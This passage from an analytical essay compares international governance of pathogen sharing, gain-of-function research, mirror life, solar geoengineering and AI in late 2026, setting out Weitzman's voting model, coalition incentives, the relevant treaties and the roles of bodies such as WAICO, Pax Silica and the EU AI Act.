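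Indonesia had found a rule in one regime that gave it bargaining power in another. It had little vaccine industry of its own, but vaccine makers everywhere needed recent viruses, so its refusal to share samples left the other side worse off without a deal. In May 2011, after four years of negotiations, the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Manufacturers that receive the samples sign contracts with the WHO in which they choose from several commitments, such as setting aside part of their pandemic vaccine for the WHO. Companies that use the network also contribute to its costs, initially a combined $28 million a year.

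Overlapping rules caused this dispute, which won poorer countries a better bargain than they had before. It also left a gap in global surveillance of H5N1, a dangerous virus. H5N1 did not start a pandemic in those years, so the gap did little visible harm, but negotiators could not have known this in advance.

The framework covered only influenza, and COVID-19 raised the same question about other diseases. In May 2025 the WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement but postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). Under the main agreement, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, drugs and tests they produce during a pandemic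 emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

Negotiators disagree mainly about genetic sequences. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want to let users obtain sequences anonymously. Developing countries want enforceable contracts, because nobody can claim a share of a vaccine from a company they can't identify. Indonesia could withhold physical samples in 2007, but a company can now begin work on some vaccines from a downloaded sequence, so the terms of access to databases matter more.

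Negotiators now have to manage an overlap between the influenza framework and the PABS annex. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a draft of the annex left open whether to exclude influenza viruses from its definition of a pathogen with pandemic potential.

Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. After the ninth round of talks ended on 13 November, they claimed "significant progress" on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They still had no final text, but they planned three more rounds between January and March 2027 and hoped to finish by May 2027.

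The United States will probably stay outside the agreement. It gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, and says its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026. It also rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a Rebel News article hostile to the agreement. American manufacturers could perhaps still sign contracts with the WHO, as some did for influenza, but their government would have no duty to encourage them. The WHO is the nearest thing to a central institution in global health, and it could not keep its largest funder as a member.

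### The ferret experiments

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced viruses that carried H5N1 genes and could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The groups wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a human pandemic, and they submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

Health, security and export rules then led officials to different conclusions. In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the methods, in case somebody copied them. Many flu researchers replied that health officials needed the details to recognize similar changes in wild viruses. The following month the researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

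In February 2012, the WHO brought together a small group of mostly flu experts. Most of them favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. They could not find a practical way to give the missing details only to those who needed them. They also had to consider the new influenza framework, because the countries that supplied viruses expected to share in the resulting knowledge, and Fouchier had worked with a virus from Indonesia.

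The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and required a licence under EU rules that draw on the Australia Group's lists. Fouchier objected but applied, and received the licence in April. By then the American board had read revised versions of both papers and changed its advice, by 12 votes to 6 in Fouchier's case. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

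Each set of officials had a reasonable concern, but nobody had the authority to weigh them all. A central body could have settled the question of publication sooner, though not necessarily better, since the experts were divided. Overlapping responsibilities caused the public quarrel, but the more serious problem was the earlier gap in oversight that allowed the risk. No international body had reviewed the experiments before the viruses were created. The US National Institutes of Health had helped to fund both groups.

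The United States has since tried to fill the gap at home. In July 2026 it prohibited federal funding for research that might seriously harm society by making a germ or other biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily (United States Government, 2026). *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), written for a group that campaigns against such work, concludes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Borderline projects go to a single review body, and scientists who fail to report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years.

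The policy applies to some laboratories abroad, because the United States pays for research in many countries. It bans federal funding for life-science research in "countries of concern" and requires other foreign laboratories to meet American standards. But according to the policy, stopping privately funded research would take a new law. A foreign laboratory that loses American money no longer has to meet American conditions, and may find a less demanding funder.

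### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses mostly one of them. Mirror life would be an organism built from the opposite forms. It doesn't exist, and WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains that it could not evolve from existing life, so somebody would have to build it. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to do so in 10 to 30 years.

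In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms, which several of them had once hoped to make. Immune systems recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it much either. It could therefore infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that many of these dangers are extrapolations, and that nobody could confirm some of them without making the organism.

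Mirror life is an extreme case of the problem with trial and error. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarizes a RAND report which argues that adapting rules along the way would give little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and it might already be too late to contain mirror life once the first experiment succeeds. The report also advises the United States to work with China and other scientific rivals from the start, since an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

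Existing agreements only partly cover mirror life. The BWC would forbid making a mirror bacterium as a weapon, but not making one out of scientific curiosity. The Cartagena Protocol, if it applied at all, would mostly concern moving the organism between countries. As with other engineered microbes, no institution is clearly responsible for deciding whether anyone should create it.

On 9 March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board published a brief calling for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. According to United Nations University, the brief suggests a dedicated global forum to define "red lines". UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium, and the American ban on funding dangerous research covers the creation of mirror organisms. However, there is no binding global prohibition, and many of the restrictions do not cover privately funded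 work.

A ban on mirror organisms should be easier to negotiate now than later, because no army or industry depends on them. But individual mirror molecules are useful, for example in drugs that the body breaks down slowly, and scientists disagree about how far work toward a mirror bacterium should be allowed to go. The Nuclear Threat Initiative proposes that scientists and security experts set the boundaries together with IBBIS, the WHO and the BWC. This would link existing bodies without creating a new one, though none of the three could enforce those boundaries.

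### A central body or better links

A central biosecurity body would be most useful for work that nobody does now, such as setting safety standards for dangerous experiments, inspecting the laboratories that carry them out, and investigating suspicious outbreaks. The WHO studies outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but neither has clear authority to investigate a suspected laboratory accident against a government's wishes. In June 2025, for example, a WHO expert group on the origin of COVID-19 reported that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal origin, but that it could not exclude a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the information it had requested.

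The number of laboratories at the highest level of containment need not rule out inspections. In 2023 the Global BioLabs project counted 51 in operation, while the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees more than a thousand nuclear sites. But inspectors who visited only those 51 would have missed the ferret experiments, which Fouchier and Kawaoka carried out one level below. Far more laboratories operate at that level, and a safety inspector could not easily tell from the equipment which experiments the staff planned.

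The larger obstacle is that the governments that would have to accept such a body have already refused weaker versions. The United States rejected the BWC protocol and left the WHO, and China withheld information from the WHO's investigators. If willing countries went ahead alone, they could improve their own laboratories and perhaps persuade others to follow, but the body might not cover the laboratories that worried them most.

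Better links among existing institutions would require less agreement than creating a central inspector, and would help with the disputes caused by overlapping rules. The Nagoya Protocol, for instance, does not apply where a more specialized agreement covers the same resources, as long as that agreement doesn't conflict with the protocol's aims. Governments could use this clause to give the WHO's rules on pathogens precedence, so that a country with a new virus wouldn't have to choose between health law and biodiversity law. Funders and journals could also agree with security officials on how to review a risky experiment before it begins. But such links can't give anyone the right to enter a laboratory that a government wants to keep closed.

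Smallpox is a rare case in which governments have accepted international inspectors for a dangerous virus. They allow only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep it, and WHO teams normally inspect both every two years. The inspectors check only whether these laboratories handle the virus safely, and do not search either country for hidden stocks. Governments could try something similar for a short list of the most dangerous experiments, beginning with laboratories that volunteer. A full inspectorate would have to wait until the great powers were willing to open their own laboratories.

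## Geoengineering: rules for an action one state could take alone

A government could hardly hide an attempt to cool the planet, whereas inspectors could search a country for years without finding a hidden stock of smallpox. The cooling would require aircraft to keep flying for years, and satellites would detect the particles they left behind. The harder problem is who should decide whether the flights take place and how much cooling they should produce.

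Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to lower the earth's temperature. The most widely discussed method would put reflective particles, such as sulphates, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. The eruption of Pinatubo in 1991 had a similar effect, cooling the earth's surface by about half a degree for a year or two. Another method would spray sea salt to brighten clouds over the ocean.

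Most ocean-based methods remove carbon dioxide instead, for instance by feeding plankton with iron, making seawater more alkaline, or sinking seaweed. They would take decades to affect the temperature, so one country could not use them to change the climate suddenly for everyone else, though it could damage marine life.

### Free riders and free drivers

Cutting emissions is expensive and benefits every country, so each government would rather others paid. This free-rider problem leads to too little action. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, describes a nearly opposite "free-driver" problem, which leads to too much solar geoengineering. He cites a rough estimate that offsetting this century's expected warming would cost $8 billion a year, which many governments could afford. If nothing stops them, the government that wants the most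 cooling can provide it, and everyone else has to live with the result.

A climate treaty has to divide large costs among its members, which governments find hardest to agree on, whereas an agreement on cooling has almost no costs to divide but has to restrain a government that may believe its own people are in danger. Weitzman's examples are Bangladesh facing floods and India facing failing harvests. Such a government may simply want a different climate from its neighbours, unlike a country subject to the unilateralist's curse.

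Weitzman's free-driver model assumes that other countries cannot easily undo the cooling, so the country that wants the most cooling sets the global temperature. *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) drops this assumption and lets countries warm the planet deliberately, for example with a powerful greenhouse gas. In its model, this option prevents the free-driver outcome. Countries may instead agree on how much to cool, agree to do nothing, or spend money working against each other, depending on how far their preferred temperatures differ.

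### A vote on the temperature

Weitzman proposes an assembly in which countries have votes in proportion to their populations. Raising the amount of geoengineering would take three quarters of the votes, and lowering it only one quarter. An executive body would carry out the decisions and penalise violations, and a court would settle disputes.

Weitzman derives the thresholds by assuming that a degree of cooling beyond what a country wants does it three times as much harm as a degree too little. Suppose the assembly considers adding slightly more cooling. Everyone who already has enough loses 3 units, and everyone who wants more gains 1. If a share *f* of the world's people already have enough, the change does more good than harm only when 3*f* is less than 1 − *f*, or *f* is below one quarter. So the increase is worthwhile only if more than three quarters of people want it, which is why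 it requires a three-quarters vote. Weitzman proves that the level of cooling that survives every such vote also minimises total harm.

In a hypothetical example, five countries of equal population want 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 degrees of cooling, and the current level is 0.1. Four of the five (80 percent) vote to raise it to 0.4, which is enough to pass. Only three (60 percent) want to go beyond 0.4 and only one (20 percent) wants to go back down, so neither change has enough votes. The cooling stays at 0.4 degrees, whereas a free driver would have imposed 1.1.

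The proof assumes that the ratio of harm from too much cooling to harm from too little is the same for every country, and Weitzman says he has no strong foundation for this. He also chose the ratio of three somewhat arbitrarily. A more cautious assembly might treat overcooling as four times as harmful as undercooling, which would raise the threshold to four fifths.

He himself calls the proposal naive, because states have very rarely let an international vote bind them. They might refuse because of how the votes would be divided. India and China each have a little over a sixth of the world's population, so together they would hold just over a third of the votes, enough to block any increase or force a reduction. The United States would have about 4 percent, so it would be agreeing to let other countries set the temperature even though it has the aircraft and money to set it alone.

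### Why a coalition might keep others out

A small country that tried to cool the planet alone would probably fail. *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (Ricke, Caldeira and Moreno-Cruz, 2013) considers it unlikely that a small actor could keep up global cooling that harmed much of the world, because the powers it harmed would intervene. They would have plenty of time to act, since particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two and the country would have to keep replacing them.

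Ricke and colleagues modeled geoengineering by coalitions of powerful countries. They used climate model results to estimate how different amounts of geoengineering would affect each region, and assumed that a coalition could act once its combined power passed a threshold and would choose the amount best for its own members. In this model, coalitions do best by being as small as possible while still strong enough to act, because each new member with different preferences would move the temperature away from what the existing members want.

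If all five invented countries joined and settled on the average of their preferences, they would cool the planet by 0.7 degrees. Suppose instead that any three are strong enough to act, and that the three wanting 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 form a coalition and choose 1.0. If each country's loss is the square of the difference between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets, the members' combined loss falls from 0.29 to 0.02, while the outsiders' rises from 0.45 to 1.17. The country that wants 0.4 would now like to join and argue for less, but the members refuse because admitting it would bring the average down to 0.85.

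This reverses the usual problem with climate clubs, which is attracting members. The table compares the possible outcomes on Weitzman's measure, which counts each degree too much as 3 and each degree too little as 1. His own rule does best because it was designed to do well on this measure.

| Who decides | Cooling (degrees) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 0 | 3.5 |
| Three-quarters vote | 0.4 | 2.7 |
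| All five, by averaging | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| Coalition of three | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| The keenest country alone | 1.1 | 6.0 |

The more countries differ in what they want, the stronger a coalition's incentive to exclude others. If the five countries had all wanted between 0.9 and 1.1 degrees, the coalition would have gained little by shutting anyone out. An agreement that guaranteed open membership would remove the advantage of keeping a coalition small, but the countries able to form a coalition have the least reason to sign such an agreement.

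### The existing rules

No treaty in force was written to govern solar geoengineering. Several agreements apply to parts of it.

| Agreement | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), decision of 2010 | Asks governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity, except small controlled studies | It is guidance, and the United States is not a member |
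| London Protocol on dumping at sea, amendment of 2013 | Would allow ocean fertilization only for research with a permit | Too few members have accepted it |
| ENMOD, the 1976 convention on environmental modification | Bans changing the environment as a weapon against another member | Cooling for peaceful purposes |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol | Protect the ozone layer, which sulphate particles can damage | Sulphur dioxide is not on the Montreal Protocol's list of controlled chemicals |
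| UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | Emissions, carbon removal and a temperature goal | No rule on reflecting sunlight |

The wording of the 2010 decision is weaker than campaigners suggest when they call it a de facto moratorium. As the CBD's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* shows, the decision "invites" governments to consider guidance "according to national circumstances and priorities". Two years later, the CBD's members noted that the precautionary approach and states' general duties under customary law were still an incomplete basis for global regulation. In a later decision, reproduced in the treaty database InforMEA, they observed that very few governments had reported any measures to carry out the guidance, and they called for more research into how geoengineering would affect biodiversity.

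At a 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, the CBD's members nonetheless reaffirmed the guidance in their earlier decisions and again called for research, according to *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*. They also cited the 2010 decision in a text on coral bleaching. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, reads this as a warning to projects that would brighten clouds to protect reefs.

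Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments approved all the major negotiating texts at the next conference, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. About a week after it closed, HOME Alliance (2026), another campaign coalition, was still urging governments to uphold the "long-standing and repeatedly reaffirmed" moratorium, so the conference apparently left the moratorium in place.

The London Protocol's amendment would be binding, but it needs acceptance by two thirds of the protocol's members, and by 2024 only about half a dozen of more than fifty had accepted it. It was designed to let members add techniques to its list, which began with ocean fertilization alone. According to ETC Group, the members announced in 2023 that they intended to regulate four more: making seawater more alkaline, growing and sinking seaweed or other biomass, brightening marine clouds, and spreading reflective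 material on the sea. The last two are forms of solar geoengineering, so a treaty about dumping could end up with some of the most specific rules on cooling, although they would not apply to aircraft in the stratosphere.

The UN Environment Assembly, the governing body of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), has tried to address geoengineering as a whole. In March 2019 Switzerland and about ten other countries asked it to commission an assessment of geoengineering and its governance. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the request, governments also disagreed about how strongly to mention precaution, and the sponsors withdrew it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering. Many African governments wanted the text to support not using the technology, others did not, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. The Assembly's next session, in December 2025, passed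 no resolution on solar geoengineering.

Governments could not agree even to request a report, because each side expected it to help the other. Opponents thought studying the technology would make it respectable, while some other governments did not want a UN body to start restricting it. Overlapping mandates had little to do with these failures.

In *Institutional complexity and private authority in global climate governance* (2017), Fariborz Zelli, Ina Möller and Harro van Asselt compare climate engineering with forest conservation and with short-lived pollutants such as soot. They argue more generally that the arrangement of institutions in each area reflects the kind of conflict involved. Governments that disagree only about means can often divide the work or leave some of it to private bodies, but disagreements about values are harder to settle. The dispute over solar geoengineering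 is partly about whether anyone should deliberately control the climate, so better coordination between the CBD and the London Protocol would not resolve it.

### Ban it, study it or bargain over it

Frank Biermann, who once proposed a world environment organization, now leads the campaign for governments to renounce solar geoengineering. In 2022 he and 15 co-authors proposed an international non-use agreement. Governments that joined would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents on it, deploy it, or support it in international institutions. They argued that nobody can know the risks well enough before deployment, that the prospect of a quick fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that existing institutions cannot control the technology fairly.

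A legal argument for the same position followed in November 2026. University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarizes an article in which Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argue that precaution normally forbids an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They say researchers could get that evidence for solar geoengineering only by exposing the world to the risks. Co-author Wolfgang Cramer, an ecologist, says that only full-scale deployment could show how the climate and ecosystems would respond. The group would still allow ordinary research on the atmosphere and climate.

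The main objection to a non-use agreement is that it restrains the governments least likely to act. A government facing deadly heat could stay out or withdraw, as five European countries left the landmine treaty once they felt threatened by Russia. Biermann and his co-authors can answer that the agreement would keep the technology from being ready when a government wanted it. This answer is partly convincing, because no existing aircraft can carry large loads of particles high enough, and designing a fleet would take years. But if someone did deploy the technology, the governments that had obeyed the ban would know less about how it was affecting them.

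David Victor made this objection in *On the Regulation of Geoengineering* in 2008, long before the non-use proposal, arguing that a taboo would restrain responsible governments but not others. He also opposed negotiating a treaty early, because governments did not yet know enough to say what they wanted and would probably agree on something vague. He wanted scientists in several countries to do research openly, assess it together and develop norms of good conduct that a treaty could later adopt. He and Keohane defended a loose regime complex for climate change on similar grounds.

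In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments, with an independent committee to oversee them. According to the University of Amsterdam, a UNEP working paper of May 2026 found that solar geoengineering was not a viable response to climate change at present, but called continued research under globally coordinated oversight prudent.

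Critics reply that the researchers would come mainly from a few rich countries, and that consulting others about an experiment does not give them the power to refuse it. Objections have sometimes stopped experiments without any international rule. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test equipment on a balloon over northern Sweden, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there, objected, and the Swedish space agency's partner company called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024. A community can stop an experiment on its own territory, but people in Bangladesh or Peru would have had no similar opportunity.

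The dispute over research is partly about what small studies are for. Cramer is right that a small release could not show how the monsoon would respond to decades of cooling. But it could show how particles clump or react with ozone, which would improve the models governments would rely on if someone else began to deploy. Weighing that benefit against the risk of making deployment more likely is a political judgement, and there is little evidence on how research has affected willingness to cut emissions.

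In *Climate Engineering in Global Climate Governance* (2014), Edward Parson proposed a third approach, linking decisions on cooling to the climate negotiations so that governments could bargain over both. For example, governments might accept a small, temporary amount of cooling only alongside deep cuts in emissions. Parson thought this could strengthen the incentive to cut emissions, although most people expected geoengineering to weaken it. Like Ricke and colleagues, he thought the danger from small states and private groups was exaggerated, and he worried more about powerful states that did secret research or claimed a right to act alone.

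Parson's approach depends on climate institutions being able to make and enforce such a bargain. The climate conference in Antalya in November 2026 ended without adopting its main decision, after the European Union, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that did not mention fossil fuels. The United States was by then outside the Paris Agreement. Threats to enforce the bargain would also become less believable the longer the cooling went on. If some governments broke their promises on emissions, others could threaten to stop the cooling, but a sudden stop would bring back the masked warming within a few years and hurt everyone.

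### Companies and local bans

Private actors have already moved faster than any of these institutions. In July 2012 a company working with a Haida village spread about 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific off western Canada, hoping to increase salmon stocks and sell carbon credits. Canada belonged to both the London Convention and the London Protocol, whose members had agreed in 2008 that ocean fertilization should be limited to legitimate research. Canadian officials searched the company's offices the year after the release.

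Make Sunsets, an American company, has released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to affect the climate, and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. It started in Mexico in 2022 and moved its launches to Nevada after the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. Mexico is a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity and the United States is not, though the company probably cared more about Mexican law than about the convention. American law requires people who modify the weather to report it, but not to get permission.

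Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle, and it says it wants governments as customers. If it succeeds, a government could act without first running its own research programme, which would weaken a central assumption of the non-use proposal. Patents would also give a private firm some influence over who could cool the planet and which particles they could use.

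Some American states have responded with bans. Tennessee passed one in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida made it a felony to release substances into the air to affect the weather, temperature or sunlight, with fines of up to $100,000. The false belief that aircraft trails are secret spraying motivated some supporters. Unlike the CBD's guidance, these laws can be enforced against a company that launches balloons in those states. But stratospheric winds carry particles around the world, so Florida's ban can't prevent flights elsewhere from cooling the state.

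National laws can govern geoengineering by companies if nearly every country able to host them has such a law. A company could move to a country without one, but an operation large enough to change the climate would need airfields, a fleet and thousands of flights a year. It could not continue for long without the host government's support, which would make it a problem between states again.

### What needs one decision-maker

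The strongest case for a single decision-maker concerns the amount of cooling. Several institutions can have different rules on seeds, with some confusion as a result, but separate cooling programmes all change the same global temperature. If two coalitions each aimed for half a degree of cooling without accounting for the other, the world would cool by about a degree. Competing programmes could also release particles at different latitudes and shift rainfall in ways that neither had planned for.

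The same body would have to control how fast the cooling began and ended. If a programme had offset a degree of warming for decades, someone would need the authority and money to keep it going through wars and financial crises, or to reduce it slowly. A second set of aircraft under different control would give some protection against a breakdown, but only if its operators waited for a common instruction before using it.

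The body that sets the level of cooling need not be a new universal organization. The countries able to deploy geoengineering could agree on the level among themselves, though Ricke and colleagues' model gives good reason to expect such a group to exclude countries with other preferences. A universal vote would be fairer but harder to obtain. If governments decided never to cool the planet, they would need a common rule against it, but not an assembly to adjust the temperature.

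Most other work can stay with several institutions. Countries can check their satellite and weather balloon measurements against one another's, and several research groups are more likely than one to notice a mistake in a climate model. National authorities can license or forbid small experiments, as long as they publish what they allow. The London Protocol's members have the expertise to judge ocean projects case by case, and the ozone treaties' scientific panel already assesses how particles would affect the ozone layer. ENMOD would still matter if a government used cooling to harm an enemy.

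It is harder to decide which institution should handle compensation. A country that suffered a drought after deployment would want a court or fund to decide whether the cooling had caused it, but climate models can often give only a probability. Separate regional bodies could handle such claims, but they would need the same evidence and similar standards, or claimants would take their cases to the most generous body.

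## Which institutions govern AI in late 2026

Since 2019, governments have created many institutions to govern AI, though they have created hardly any to govern efforts to cool the planet. Most of the AI institutions can only hold discussions, publish guidance or run tests. Of the bodies in the table, only the European Union can fine a company or take its product off the market.

| Body | Members | Powers | Main backer |
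|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Yearly discussion, which the co-chairs summarize | UN General Assembly |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | A yearly report that does not prescribe policy | UN General Assembly |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | A voluntary code for AI developers | Japan, which began it in 2023 |
| OECD | 38 countries | Non-binding principles and data on incidents | Its members, mostly rich democracies |
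| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding in 2024 | Joint tests of AI models | The United States at first, later Britain |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open to countries outside Europe too | Legal duties for states that ratify it, but no inspectors | Council of Europe |
| EU AI Act | The 27 EU countries | Fines and recalls | European Union |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 founding signatories | Training, joint projects and work on standards | China |
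| Pax Silica | About two dozen countries | Non-binding cooperation on chips, minerals and export controls | United States |
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Talks and a channel for incidents | Both presidents |

### The UN and the Western bodies

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel in August 2025. Governments held the Dialogue's first session in Geneva in July 2026 and plan to hold the next in New York in May 2027. Governments can't adopt binding rules through the Dialogue. The panel reviews existing research, and its members serve as individuals, with no more than two from any one country. Neither body deals with military AI.

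The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. But when it appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegation considered the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

The OECD and the G7 work closely together on AI. OECD members agreed on principles for AI in 2019, and the organization's staff now track AI incidents. The G7's code of conduct, published in October 2023, asks developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and to share information about incidents, among other things. Companies write their own reports on how they follow the code, and the OECD collects them. The G7 has no penalty for a company that ignores the code.

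The safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models, usually with the developer's permission. Their network has no authority over companies. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024, but signing does not oblige them to carry it out, and the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect. It does not cover national defence. States must apply its principles to their public authorities but have some choice over how to deal with private companies, so even a state that ratifies it could place few new duties on the companies building advanced AI.

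The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers an AI system or model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

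The EU can do this because access to its market is a club good, which it can withhold. The other Western bodies have nothing comparable. But a developer could keep a model out of Europe to avoid the Act, and a government developing AI for its own army would not need the European market.

### China's organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. By 12 August the agreement had 38 signatories, none of them from the G7 or the EU.

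The fullest account of WAICO's terms is *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an opinion article by Anna Sytnik (Сытник), a Russian adviser on the BRICS group of emerging economies. Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if members can't reach consensus. The organization deals only with civilian AI. Members settle disputes by consultation, without binding arbitration.

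China therefore has no more votes than Laos. Its influence would come through the secretariat in Shanghai, its money and its technology. Sytnik points out that the agreement puts no limit on one donor's share of the budget, requires no public register of contributions, and creates no permanent independent body of technical experts. China has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered a weather-warning system to 30 of them. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organization doesn't need formal authority to shape how countries use AI. This seems right, because a country that trains its engineers on Chinese models will probably keep using them.

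WAICO was still getting started in November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the 38 to approve the agreement, and Russia followed later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so the two may be mixed up. Members had already met in Beijing, at a meeting that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the first summit. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics there and asked for action against military AI, which is outside the organization's mandate.

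### The American coalition

The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals for AI. Its members, which include Japan, South Korea and Australia, get access to joint investment projects, and the United States wants them to coordinate their export controls. In June 2026 a wider group of 35 countries and regions signed a statement on AI cooperation, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

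Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. By August the US State Department had drafted a letter telling Pax Silica's 35 signatories that they could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether the wording would change (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, AsiaOne, 2026). The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries could not "have it both ways".

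On 15 November the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure. Most members, including Kazakhstan, did not sign. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on "SI security and resilience", according to the State Department text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The declaration is mainly about keeping technology from hostile countries, and it sets no limit on what its signatories may build.

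### The Security Council and the Trump–Xi summits

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026, when Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run the leading American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, spoke about its dangers. The United States again rejected international control. Because the United States has a veto, the Council cannot create such control unless American policy changes.

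Two days later, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to a more limited arrangement. The White House fact sheet describes a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two governments would tell each other.

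Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese government's account, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough. Xi also called for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This was Xi's proposal, and it did not mention weapons.

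The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In November 2024, by contrast, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts.

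Bessent's version would cover far more than the 2024 commitment, since armies use AI for tasks ranging from choosing targets to ordering spare parts. Without a text, nobody knows whether "involved" means approving each strike or only setting the rules beforehand. The two governments could also remember the conversation differently. Bessent's account is useful evidence that they discussed the subject, but it does not yet establish a rule that either could accuse the other of breaking.

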